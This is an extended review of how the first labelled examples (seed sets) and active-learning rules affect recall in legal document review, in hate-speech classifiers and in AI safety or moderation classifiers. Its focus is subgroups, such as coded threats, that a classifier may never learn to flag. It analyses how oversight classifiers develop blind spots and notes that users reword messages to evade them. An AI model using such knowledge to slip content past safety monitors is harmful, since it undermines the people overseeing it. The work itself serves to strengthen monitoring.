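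Cormack and Grossman ran the method on 211 topics, including 103 Reuters news subjects. In a few cases, it found hardly any relevant documents beyond the seed. They argued that a reviewer would notice and try another seed. That is reasonable when the whole search fails. But if the search finds one subgroup and misses another, the reviewer still sees plenty of relevant documents and has no reason to suspect a problem.

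### Recall for each kind of document

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated reviews of topics with several subgroups, which they called facets. They found that continuous active learning reached high recall on each one. Grossman and Cormack later explained that the facets included both file types and subject areas. The model may find some kinds of document sooner than others, but once those become scarce it moves on to the rest. Relevance feedback can reach the coded threats in the same way, after the open ones run out.

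Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a review finds a share R of all relevant documents, a subgroup that makes up a share s of them must have recall of at least 1 − (1 − R)/s. At 95% overall recall, a subgroup that makes up 20% of the relevant documents must have at least 75% recall, and one that makes up 10% must have at least 50%. A subgroup that makes up 5% could be missed entirely. The finding is therefore most informative about small subgroups, for which high overall recall doesn't guarantee any minimum recall.

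There is some outside support. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes the Total Recall Track at TREC as a controlled simulation of methods for finding nearly everything relevant. Assessors in the track sorted relevant documents into subfolders by subject, and according to Grossman and Cormack, systems with high recall overall also had high recall in each subfolder. They also cite an independent reproduction by Thomas Gricks, who co-wrote the 2013 warning about hand-picked seed sets and later joined Catalyst, a maker of review software.

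Whether reviewers reach the harder subgroups depends on when they stop. Grossman and Cormack recommend stopping when the irrelevant documents read outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000. In the running example, suppose reviewers read the 900 open threats first, with no false alarms. Under this rule, they then read about 1,900 harmless messages before stopping. If the 100 coded threats are scattered evenly through the remaining list, the reviewers have an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If the model has ranked them all in the bottom half, the reviewers will see none unless retraining moves some up.

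These studies persuaded some lawyers that the seed set was no longer worth much argument. A US court wrote in its *Opinion & Order* (2015) that the seed set's contents were "much less significant" under continuous active learning. Grossman and Cormack went further in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (2014), arguing, according to Roitblat's summary in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, that lawyers could under certain conditions rely on scientific studies of a method instead of measuring the result of each review. Roitblat objected that laboratory success may not predict how a method performs in a particular case. His objection is strong for blind spots, because an average over past collections can't show whether the present one contains a code that nobody on the team can read.

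### Different searchers, similar results

Catalyst's team also tested the seed set by having different people start the same review. *A Constrained Approach to Manual Total Recall* (Pickens, Gricks and colleagues, 2015) used ten topics in a collection of about 290,000 emails. On most topics, each of three reviewers worked alone for an hour. The first ran many varied searches and moved on quickly, the second searched for relevant documents in the ordinary way, and the third spent most of the hour researching the topic and writing an artificial relevant document. They marked an average of 145, 93 and 28 documents per topic, respectively.

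The team then ran continuous active learning from each reviewer's documents. The best and worst starts differed by an average of 671 documents at 50% recall and 851 at 90%, which is very little in a collection of that size. The varied searches did clearly better on the two rarest topics, which had 227 and 506 relevant documents, but the team warned that this could be due to chance.

A mistake in preparing the text hurt performance much more than any choice of seed documents. To save time, the team had removed very common words, including "one", "Florida" and "action". One of the topics was affirmative action in Florida, where the state programme was called One Florida. Without these words, the model needed 97,112 documents to reach 95% recall. When the team restored more words and added short phrases, the model needed 4,332 with the same seed documents. A blind spot that seems to be caused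 by the seed set may therefore be caused by limits on what the model can represent.

In a larger trial, reported in *An Exploration of Total Recall with Multiple Manual Seedings* (2016), Pickens, Gricks and colleagues had four reviewers each find about 25 documents for each of 34 topics, which gave 136 starting points. Half came from a single search that the reviewer wrote without seeing any documents, and half from several searches. In 132 cases, continuous active learning reached high recall after a similar amount of reading. Three of the four exceptions began with a single search. Pooling all four reviewers' documents matched or beat the best individual start on 21 topics, but did no better than the worst on five.

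Expert help didn't give a clear advantage in the wider contest either. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, report that the fully automatic baseline scored 0.71, measured at the point where precision and recall are equal, while two human-assisted entries scored 0.67 and 0.51. They investigated whether chance and other factors confounded the comparison, so these scores don't show that human searching makes results worse.

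Catalyst's trials are better evidence than a comparison of random and keyword seed sets, because people tend to leave things out in ways that random samples don't. But the reviewers were trying to cover the topic, and nobody deliberately withheld a subgroup as Silcock and Löwe did with their one-sided starts.

### Where the answer keys came from

A simulated review can detect a missed document only if its answer key marks that document as relevant. For the four real matters in the 2014 study, Cormack and Grossman's answer key was the set of documents that lawyers had handed over at the end of the original review. The simulation therefore counted a document as irrelevant if the original search had never brought it to a reviewer.

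This is another example of the selective labels problem. If the original lawyers in the price-fixing case never found the lunch invitations, a simulated review that found them would appear to have wasted its effort. New methods therefore look better the more closely they resemble the original search. In Matter D, a nine-term keyword search matched 94.5% of the documents in the key, which is remarkably high for a keyword search. The original review may have relied on similar terms, though a well-chosen query could also explain the result.

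The four Enron matters have less of this weakness because their key came from a stratified random sample of the collection. Volunteers judged the sample, and a senior lawyer corrected their judgments where participants appealed. A large enough subgroup could appear in that sample even if every system missed it. Since the Enron results look much like those from the real matters, the poor keys in the real matters probably don't explain the main finding about effort, but they weaken any claim that the reviews found every kind of relevant document.

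The 2016 Catalyst trial had a related problem because the assessors who built its answer key didn't judge every document, and the contest counted unjudged ones as irrelevant. The assessors had used their own searches and an algorithm that represented text in the same way as the contest's baseline system. Pickens and colleagues noticed that their runs found many unjudged documents that the baseline did not. They spot-checked some and thought a fairly large number were relevant on some topics and almost none on others. They suggested that their method may have found a facet the assessors had missed. If so, the agreement among 132 starting points partly shows that they all led to the documents in the key, and is weaker evidence about relevant documents outside it.

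The Reuters collection has complete labels, so this objection doesn't apply there. Continuous active learning still did well on it, though finding journalists' articles on broad subjects is easier than finding documents written by people who want to hide what they mean.

### When the review stops early

Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, studied lawyers who want a good model after a short period of training and don't intend to read every relevant document. This is closer to what a safety team does. They used four confidential legal matters, each with about 277,000 to 413,000 documents, of which 3.6% to 38.6% were relevant. Lawyers had reviewed every document in all four, an advantage over the answer keys from the earlier real matters.

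The team compared five ways to pick a seed set of 500 documents: random sampling, two kinds of keyword sampling, and two kinds of sampling from clusters of similar documents. They combined these with six rules for choosing 250 more documents in each round, which gave 30 combinations per matter and about 115,000 trained models. The rules included relevance feedback, uncertainty sampling, random selection and mixtures. A new rule chose documents with scores closest to the cut-off at which the model would reach 75% recall. For each model, they calculated the share of the collection that people had read in training or that the model then classified as relevant at 75% recall.

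The seed set usually made only a modest difference, which faded over the rounds. But relevance feedback, the rule used in continuous active learning, was the most sensitive to it. The seed set also had a larger effect in the legal matter with 3.6% prevalence, where keyword and cluster seed sets beat random ones in the early rounds. That prevalence is still about 200 times what OpenAI's moderation team found for hateful content with threats, so the seed set could matter more for rare harms.

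This can be consistent with the finding that the seed set hardly matters in continuous active learning, because the studies measured different things. A slow start adds some work for people who read until the relevant documents run out, but it may have no other effect. If they instead stop after 20 rounds and rely on the model, it gets no more training to learn what it has missed.

One of the matters, Project C, shows how the two uses differ. After 10 rounds of relevance feedback, people had to review 24% of the collection to reach 75% recall, and after 40 rounds they had to review 33%. With the new rule, they had to review 14% at both points. More labels made the relevance feedback model worse at sorting the remaining documents, perhaps because many of the labels were for similar, obviously relevant documents.

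Relevance feedback eventually caught up, with a best result of 13.6% after 148 rounds, when people had read 37,500 documents and the model had only about 100 left to classify as relevant. Uncertainty sampling reached 13.2% after 25 rounds, with 6,750 documents read and about 30,000 left to the model. Relevance feedback caught up because people had read almost all the relevant documents, so its result no longer depended on having a good model.

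Mahoney and colleagues measured recall for the whole target class, not for subgroups. Even if a seed set had little effect on overall recall, it could have determined which 25% of the relevant documents the model missed.

### From a closed collection to new messages

An oversight classifier has to judge messages that nobody has read. In continuous active learning, each model is used only to pick the next batch for people to read. Cormack and Grossman wrote that how well the model would classify an independent sample is "irrelevant to this purpose", and that people discard it after use. The strongest evidence from legal review therefore concerns the documents that people eventually find, and is of little use for judging how accurate the last model would be on new material.

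The other difference is that a legal collection is finite. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, point out that labelling effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant documents. Lawyers can find and label all of a few thousand relevant documents, but a service that keeps receiving open threats can never finish labelling them.

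Simple active learning is a better comparison, since it ends with a frozen model. In Matter A of the 2014 study, a model trained on 2,000 documents would have required people to read a total of 210,000 to reach 75% recall. With 5,000 training documents the total fell to 42,000, and with 8,000 it fell to 12,000. A weak early model can therefore improve a great deal with a few thousand more labels. But the test used the same collection that supplied the training documents, and again measured only overall recall. Users also change their wording to get past a deployed safety classifier, which people writing old company emails had no reason to do.

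A safety team could apply more of the legal result by taking a fixed archive of past messages, running continuous active learning until harmful ones became scarce, and training its final classifier on everything it found. This is an inference from legal review that no experiment in this line of work has tested on an oversight classifier. The final training set would also need harmless and borderline messages, because Project C shows that a long run of top-scored examples can produce a poor classifier.

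### Prompts in place of a seed set

By 2026, lawyers could also use generative AI, which needs no labelled seed set. Someone writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and a language model applies it to each document. In a June 2026 report, the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's generative tool, aiR, with Relativity's machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Redgrave reported recall of 88% for the generative tool and 64% for the machine-learning one.

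*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that these figures measured different tasks. Junior lawyers had removed the documents they considered irrelevant from the machine-learning tool's selections, but nobody had done this for the generative tool. The table compares the tools' recall under the same conditions.

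| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

The machine-learning tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents by the time it reached 97.2%, so that result doesn't show a practical advantage for machine learning. A fairer comparison is with a version of continuous active learning that trains a reusable classifier on a fixed number of labels. With 2,000 labels from the junior lawyers, it roughly matched the generative tool. Cormack and Grossman concluded that the approaches were comparable in this case, though they were again testing methods of their own design. The recall figures are also based on only 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the generative tool's 88% is 78% to 94%.

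When a tool classifies documents from a prompt, the first human judgement is a written description, much like the policy or constitution behind a guard model. The tool reads every document, so a low early score can't leave a subgroup unexamined while people label other documents. This removes one route to lock-in. But if the description omits a kind of relevant document or defines it too narrowly, the same error can affect the whole collection. The artificial seed documents of 2015 also came from a written request, but the model then learned from reviewers' verdicts, which could override its wording. A fixed prompt isn't corrected this way unless someone reads a sample of the rejected documents and revises it.

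It also matters whose idea of relevance goes into the prompt. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted. A prompt based on either view would score poorly against the other. Redgrave has kept its prompts and its method for developing them confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool's misses came from the wording. The sample contained only nine misses, too few to show whether the tool consistently missed a particular kind of document.

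The opioid cases also received heavy press coverage, so the tool's language model may have learned about them before anyone wrote a prompt. The older models lacked this source of information. Cormack and Grossman warn that the results may not apply to a dispute that nobody has written about.

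## Do pretrained language models correct a one-sided start?

Most of the models in the experiments so far learned about language only from the documents people labelled for them. A pretrained language model can already turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to place messages with similar meanings close together. If coded threats lie near open ones, labels for open threats may be enough for a classifier to recognise both, or at least to give coded threats scores high enough for uncertainty sampling to pick them. But the embedding may place coded threats among friendly notes. The classifier would then confidently pass them as harmless, and they would become a missed cluster, as in the older models.

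### Conflicting cues and missing cues

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) supports the hopeful view. One test used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, digitally edited onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a model could do well on them by learning only the background. With a pretrained vision model, uncertainty sampling picked far more mismatched pictures, such as waterbirds on land, than random sampling would. Accuracy on a balanced test was 11 percentage points higher than with the same number of labels for randomly chosen pictures. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either didn't help or did harm.

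A straight boundary could separate bird types and backgrounds much better in the pretrained model's internal representation, which may explain the result. If the model represents the bird and the background as distinct features, a picture of a waterbird on land gives conflicting evidence, so its score falls near the middle and uncertainty sampling selects it.

The gain was much smaller for text. Tamkin and colleagues had RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Uncertainty sampling raised accuracy by 1 point on average, and by 2.5 points at the worst tenth percentile of reviewers. The method still picked extra reviews from rare product categories, although the model was never given the category names.

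A coded threat may not give the model conflicting evidence. The note about the recipient's children uses friendly words and mentions a school, and it reads as a threat only to someone who knows the context. Research on hate speech suggests that this difficulty is real. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites an earlier finding that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, separate explicit hate well but group implicit hate with harmless text. Hate also takes different forms against different groups, so a model that has learned one kind of attack may not recognise another. For example, *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that comparisons to parasites are more common in attacks on immigrants than on women.

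### A controlled test on news and hate speech

Silcock and Löwe tested the two possibilities directly in their experiment with one-sided seed sets. They used DistilRoBERTa, a compressed pretrained language model, as the classifier and retrained it from its original pretrained state in every round. Each seed set had 100 documents, half of them from the target class, and each of the ten rounds added another 100 labels. They compared random sampling with eight active learning rules and repeated every combination 25 times.

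In the news task, the target class was articles about world affairs or sport, thinned out to 1% of the collection. Business and technology articles made up the rest. All 50 target-class articles in the seed set were about world affairs. In the other task, the target class was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. All 50 examples in the seed set attacked Muslims, the largest of the eight groups, because a keyword search would be most likely to find such comments. Of the 424 target-class comments in the training data, 240 attacked the other seven groups.

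The table shows how much of each subgroup the final classifiers found in the test set.

| Rule | What it picks | Omitted sports articles found | Omitted hate speech found | Anti-Muslim hate speech found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any documents | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least-confidence sampling | Documents with scores closest to 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | Documents whose scores vary most when parts of the model are switched off at random | 87% | 9% | 23% |
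| Core-Set | Documents farthest from any labelled one | 90% | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | A varied batch, weighted towards uncertain documents | 91% | 10% | 22% |
| Contrastive active learning | Documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions | 86% | 14% | 20% |
| Discriminative active learning | Documents least like the labelled set | 91% | 55% | 53% |
| Class-balanced version 1 | The same, with half the batch from each predicted class | 91% | 37% | 34% |
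| Class-balanced version 2 | The same, from a pool with equal numbers of each predicted class | 90% | 12% | 29% |

On news, pretrained models did correct a one-sided start. With every active learning rule, the classifier found 86% to 91% of the omitted sports articles, a higher share than it found of world affairs articles, a subject the seed set included. Random sampling would have labelled only about five sports articles per run, yet the resulting classifier still found 56% of the sports articles. A few examples help a lot when the pretrained model already represents sport as a distinct subject.

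On hate speech, most rules left a gap between the last two columns. Silcock and Löwe compare these columns to tell whether a rule has corrected the one-sided start, since a classifier that merely flags more comments will find more of both kinds. The gap was wide with random sampling, but with discriminative active learning the classifier found about the same share of each kind.

### Looking for documents unlike the labelled ones

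*Discriminative Active Learning* (Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proposed choosing items to label so that the labelled set becomes indistinguishable from the unlabelled pool. In each round, the program trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell whether an item is labelled or unlabelled. It then picks the items the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled, because these differ most from those already labelled.

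Picking all 100 at once might produce 100 near-copies. Silcock and Löwe therefore had the program pick five, count them as labelled and train a new discriminator before picking the next five. Training the discriminator requires only a record of which items have been chosen, not their actual labels, so people label the whole batch at the end.

A one-sided seed set affects this rule differently. The rule ignores the main classifier's score, so the program can still pick a comment that the classifier confidently scores at 0.02. With 50 anti-Muslim comments already in the labelled set, hate speech against other groups differs more from that set than further anti-Muslim comments do. Over ten rounds, the rule picked 101 target-class comments, 94 of which attacked one of the omitted groups.

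The labels still have some influence, because the discriminator uses the main classifier's representation of each comment, which was shaped by training on the labels. In both tasks, the rule picked eight or nine times as many target-class documents as random sampling would have, and it is unclear why. A rule that only made the labelled set mirror the pool would find few examples of a rare class. Core-Set also looks for documents far from the labelled ones, but it found few target-class comments, and Silcock and Löwe can't explain the difference. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had tested the discriminator method only on images, where it did about as well as the best existing rules and none was clearly better than uncertainty sampling with large batches.

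Coded threats could be harder for this rule to find than hate speech against another religion. A comment attacking Christians probably looks unlike both the anti-Muslim and the harmless comments in the seed set, but a coded threat about a school may closely resemble harmless notes about schools that people have already labelled. The discriminator would then have no basis for picking the threat.

The method also does worse than least-confidence sampling on easy tasks. On news, it picked 83 target-class articles compared with 219, and its F1 was 0.63 compared with 0.73. The class-balanced versions are meant to narrow this gap by using the classifier's predictions to divide the pool. That helped on news, where 50% to 60% of the documents predicted to be in the target class were in it. On hate speech, only about 10% were, and both versions recovered less of the omitted groups than the original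 method.

### Was the one-sided start to blame?

Least-confidence sampling did badly even when the seed set covered all the religious groups. It found only 5% of the target class, or between five and six of the 110 target-class comments in the test set. Even if all the comments it found had attacked the seven smaller groups, it would have found less than 10% of the comments attacking those groups. The one-sided start can therefore explain, at most, a fall from about 10% to 2% in the share of those comments found.

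The labels collected by least-confidence sampling also don't fit a simple story of missed clusters. Silcock and Löwe report that 39% of the 69 target-class comments it picked attacked the omitted groups, compared with 64% of the target class in the pool. They attribute this gap to confident rejection of the omitted groups. But 39% of 69 is about 27 comments, and 1,000 random labels would include only about eight from those groups. People therefore labelled more than three times as many of these comments as they would have under random sampling, yet the resulting classifier recognised fewer of them.

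The full-coverage start also did badly on anti-Muslim comments, finding 10% compared with 49% for random sampling, despite having more examples to learn from. Perhaps the model flagged very little because its training set contained hundreds of borderline harmless comments. Some training runs may also have failed outright. Margatina and Aletras warn that fine-tuning a pretrained model on few labels sometimes produces a useless model, and that researchers have no agreed way to handle this during active learning. The standard deviation of recall from the full-coverage start was about twice the average, so many runs probably found almost nothing while a few did much better. This variation is consistent with either explanation.

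Random sampling gives clearer evidence that the start mattered. With random sampling, the classifier found 35% of the target class when the seed set covered all the groups and 31% when it was one-sided, but the 31% combines 49% of anti-Muslim comments with 17% of the rest. If the first classifier's recall was roughly even across groups, the one-sided start halved recall on the omitted groups. The damage remained after 1,000 further labels, partly because only about 12 of them would have been in the target class, compared with 50 in the seed set. More random labelling would probably have reduced the gap, so the classifier was recovering slowly and did not necessarily have a permanent blind spot.

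The small test set limits the precision of these figures. It contained 63 comments against the omitted groups. Of these, 26 attacked Jews and 19 attacked Christians, but only three each attacked atheists and Hindus, and one attacked Mormons. All 25 runs used the same test comments, so repeating the experiment averaged out chance variation in the seed sets and training, but not in the choice of test comments. The result mainly shows whether a classifier that starts with examples of hate speech against Muslims learns to detect hate speech against Jews and Christians.

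None of the classifiers was good enough to use on its own, since precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2 for every rule. Discriminative active learning had an F1 of 0.16 and 54% recall, which implies a precision of about 0.1, so roughly nine out of ten comments it flagged were false alarms. That was still far better than guessing, since only 1.4% of the test comments were in the target class. Its F1 was not significantly different from the best, so it recovered the omitted groups without an obvious loss elsewhere.

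Silcock and Löwe used one small model, one labelling budget and two datasets, and rankings of active learning rules often change with the set-up. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran more than 4.6 million combinations of settings to find out why published comparisons disagree. They found, among other things, that the way a rule was implemented had a surprisingly large influence. Silcock and Löwe themselves had to replace part of the software library's version of BADGE because it was wrong. Discriminative active learning had a large advantage on hate speech, but this result needs repeating on other tasks before a safety team relies on it.

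### Earlier results that looked reassuring

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) found in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* that the starting set hardly mattered for one of the two classifiers they tested. The classifiers were FastText, a small and fast neural model, and naive Bayes, an older method that adds up the evidence from individual words. In 2,304 experiments on eight large text collections, they measured how much uncertainty sampling's selections overlapped when it began from different random seed sets.

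Training FastText involves some chance, so two runs from the same seed set don't select exactly the same items. The useful comparison is therefore between the overlap of runs from different seed sets and the overlap of runs from the same set.

| Collection | FastText, different seed sets | FastText, same seed set | Naive Bayes, different seed sets | Naive Bayes, same seed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
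| Sogou news | 77.8% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 100% |
| AG News | 68.7% | 70.1% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 42.9% | 43.7% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 48.4% | 48.8% | 15.0% | 100% |

Changing the seed set made almost no difference with FastText beyond the ordinary variation between runs, but with naive Bayes it sometimes changed most of the items chosen. Margatina and Aletras's summary that different seed sets had no effect therefore fits only FastText.

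Prabhu and colleagues didn't test a one-sided start. They drew every seed set at random from collections with equal numbers in each class, and they excluded situations in which new kinds of item appear later. Their labeling budgets were also very large. On AG News, they used 23,400 labels (39 rounds of 600), more than 20 times as many as Silcock and Löwe used. FastText started from random values, so pretraining can't explain its stability. The study gives good reason not to worry about which random sample a team draws, if the classes are common and the budget is large.

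In *Active Learning for BERT*, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2020) came closer to a safety team's situation by using BERT, an early pretrained language model, and taking the seed set from a keyword query. According to Silcock and Löwe, active learning improved recall most in this setting. But the study measured recall over the whole target class, so the improvement could have come from finding more documents like those that matched the query. The target classes were also much more common, making up at least 5% to 10% of documents.

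### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies use newer or larger models, but each tests only part of the question. The prompt-screening model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) is the closest to a deployed oversight classifier. Its developers removed four of 16 harm topics from the training data and measured how F1 changed on each. F1 stayed at 98.9 for false information, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence and fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations. If the copyright test contained only harmful prompts, precision would be perfect and recall would have fallen from 77% to 45%.

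This classifier had 86 million parameters, about the same as the one Silcock and Löwe used, so size doesn't explain why omissions affected it less. Its training data still covered 12 other harms, some closely related to the missing ones. For instance, the developers removed one misinformation topic but kept another about causing material harm through misinformation. None of the remaining harms was as closely related to copyright. A seed set that covers many harms may therefore protect a classifier against some omissions, but this experiment involved no rounds of labelling, so it can't show whether the copyright gap would have lasted.

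Other researchers look for knowledge of harm in large language models by training probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports accurate probes for 55 kinds of harm, each trained on just ten harmful prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% from probes on Llama-3.1-8B. These results suggest that the models' representations contain a good boundary between harmful and harmless content, but they don't show that a classifier would learn it from examples of only one kind of harm.

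*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that pretrained models correct a one-sided start. Probes did poorly on prompts from outside their training distribution, apparently because they had learned superficial patterns. Yet the language models the probes were built on, when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, correctly identified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. A classifier may therefore fail to use information about harm that the underlying model has. The harmful prompts came from well-known collections, so the high scores may not extend to requests in coded language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes can also make the opposite error, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

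The nearest large-model test of repeated labelling uses images. In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) began each search with one relevant picture and five irrelevant ones, and had the user label ten more per round for up to 25 rounds. They divided each target class into 32 clusters and counted how many the search reached. Their rule picks pictures with scores just above 0.5, then higher ones, and turns to scores below 0.5 only if the batch isn't full. They report that it consistently covered more of the class than strong alternatives, including discriminative active learning. Since the rule depends on the classifier's scores, its success suggests that those scores can guide a search to the rest of a class when pretrained features group the class well. One picture is enough to reach a cluster, though, so high coverage doesn't guarantee high recall in each cluster.

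A large model can also supply some of the labels. *LAUD* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model to get past the cold start. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of a large pretrained model and a small classifier. People label some of the documents on which the combined score is uncertain, and the large model labels the rest. The method cut labelling costs by more than half compared with the best alternative, but it started from random seed sets, and the results are reported only for whole classes. On the text collections, the large model's predictions averaged only 6% to 53% accuracy across classes. In a safety classifier built this way, if the large model recognised coded threats, the small one could learn to recognise them without a human-labelled example. But if both models confidently scored the threats as harmless, the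 threats would enter the training set labelled harmless before anyone had read them.

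## How do the first examples shape classifiers for harmful content?

Before companies trained safety classifiers on their own traffic, researchers trained similar ones on public collections of abusive posts. A random sample would have contained too little abuse, so they usually searched for it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. They studied six popular datasets and found that none of the creators relied on random sampling alone. The classifiers they tested are now out of date, but the study shows in detail how the search for abusive posts can determine what a classifier learns.

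### Search terms and a few busy authors

For three of the six datasets, the creators began with a roughly random sample and added posts more likely to be abusive, such as comments by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the creators chose the topics or search terms. One of these, a set of about 16,000 tweets known as Waseem, became the field's most popular dataset. Its creators had searched for phrases that tend to accompany abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should be football commentators. The words "football", "sport" and "commentator" therefore appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

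Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. In another test, they deleted 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse and retrained the classifier. Its F1 on the same dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7.

In the same dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well by learning these three accounts' usual subjects and phrasing. It could then easily miss racism on subjects that the first account never mentioned, though Wiegand and colleagues didn't measure recall on such tweets.

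They tested each classifier on the other datasets, and the table averages the results by type of test dataset. Each score is the average of the F1 for abuse and the F1 for everything else, so a classifier that flags nothing can still score nearly 50.

| Training dataset | How its creators gathered it | Same dataset | Other near-random datasets | Other topic or keyword datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
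| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Near-random | 88.2 | 81.0 | 62.2 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Near-random | 87.3 | 77.4 | 64.1 |
| Razavi (mixed) | Near-random | 83.3 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Warner (mixed) | Topic or keyword | 71.8 | 53.3 | 57.4 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Topic or keyword | 80.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Topic or keyword | 70.4 | 66.1 | 57.5 |

The classifier trained on Waseem lost 22 points on both types of test, which suggests that its good score on its own dataset came largely from shortcuts. But the classifier trained on Kumar, whose creators chose Facebook pages by topic, lost only 4 points on the near-random datasets, less than any other. The datasets also differ in platform and definition of abuse. Researchers who later applied both kinds of sampling to a single large dataset found that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling.

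The choice of search terms also matters. The three topic and keyword datasets contained more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes and sarcasm, than the near-random ones. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the ones with more keywords had a smaller share of real abuse among their offensive posts. Both findings can be true because searching for a controversial topic can turn up insults without swear words, and searching for swear words turns up a lot of swearing that attacks nobody.

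Choosing better search terms may not be enough. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested. The bias tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keywords, so the mix of keywords probably isn't the whole cause. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes one team that automated the choice of keywords to reduce the dataset creators' influence. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper by Wiegand and others, instead recommends dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and studying each separately, which would help with known subtypes.

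All of these were finished datasets, so they show what a classifier learns from a one-sided collection but not whether further rounds of labelling would have corrected it.

### Identity words as evidence of abuse

A dataset can be misleading even if it wasn't collected by searching for particular words. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn that it doesn't make a comment toxic.

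Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and added 4,620 passages to the training data from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected terms harmlessly. They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half toxic and half not, built by inserting each term into the same templates. Differences in false alarm rates between terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages made the differences slightly larger, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

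Adding less than 4% to the training data removed a good part of the error, which is encouraging. But the team knew which words to look for and could take plenty of harmless sentences about gay people from Wikipedia. A team that has overlooked some kind of harmful message doesn't know what to look for and has no easy source of examples. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed harmful messages, because people complain about them and reviewers see them.

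The cause of such an error isn't always clear from the classifier. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible causes: who uses the platform, the labelers' biases, and how the team chose items to label.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system inherited some of these problems. OpenAI started with public texts and texts written by GPT-3, then added real messages that the model helped choose. Markov and colleagues report that early versions classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another version gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. Staff found this problem when they looked for weaknesses before a release.

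The paper also shows how much real traffic can improve a classifier that starts out poor. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on a sample of real traffic. This measure summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Each column adds training data to the one before it.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic |
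|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The classifier was nearly useless on self-harm until it was trained on labels from real traffic, and then it improved about sevenfold. This is good evidence that a whole category can recover from a very weak start. But the team had named self-harm as a category, and had measured and tried to improve the classifier's performance on it. A subgroup that nobody has named, such as coded threats within the violence category, would not get this attention, and the category's score could rise even if the classifier got no better at detecting that subgroup.

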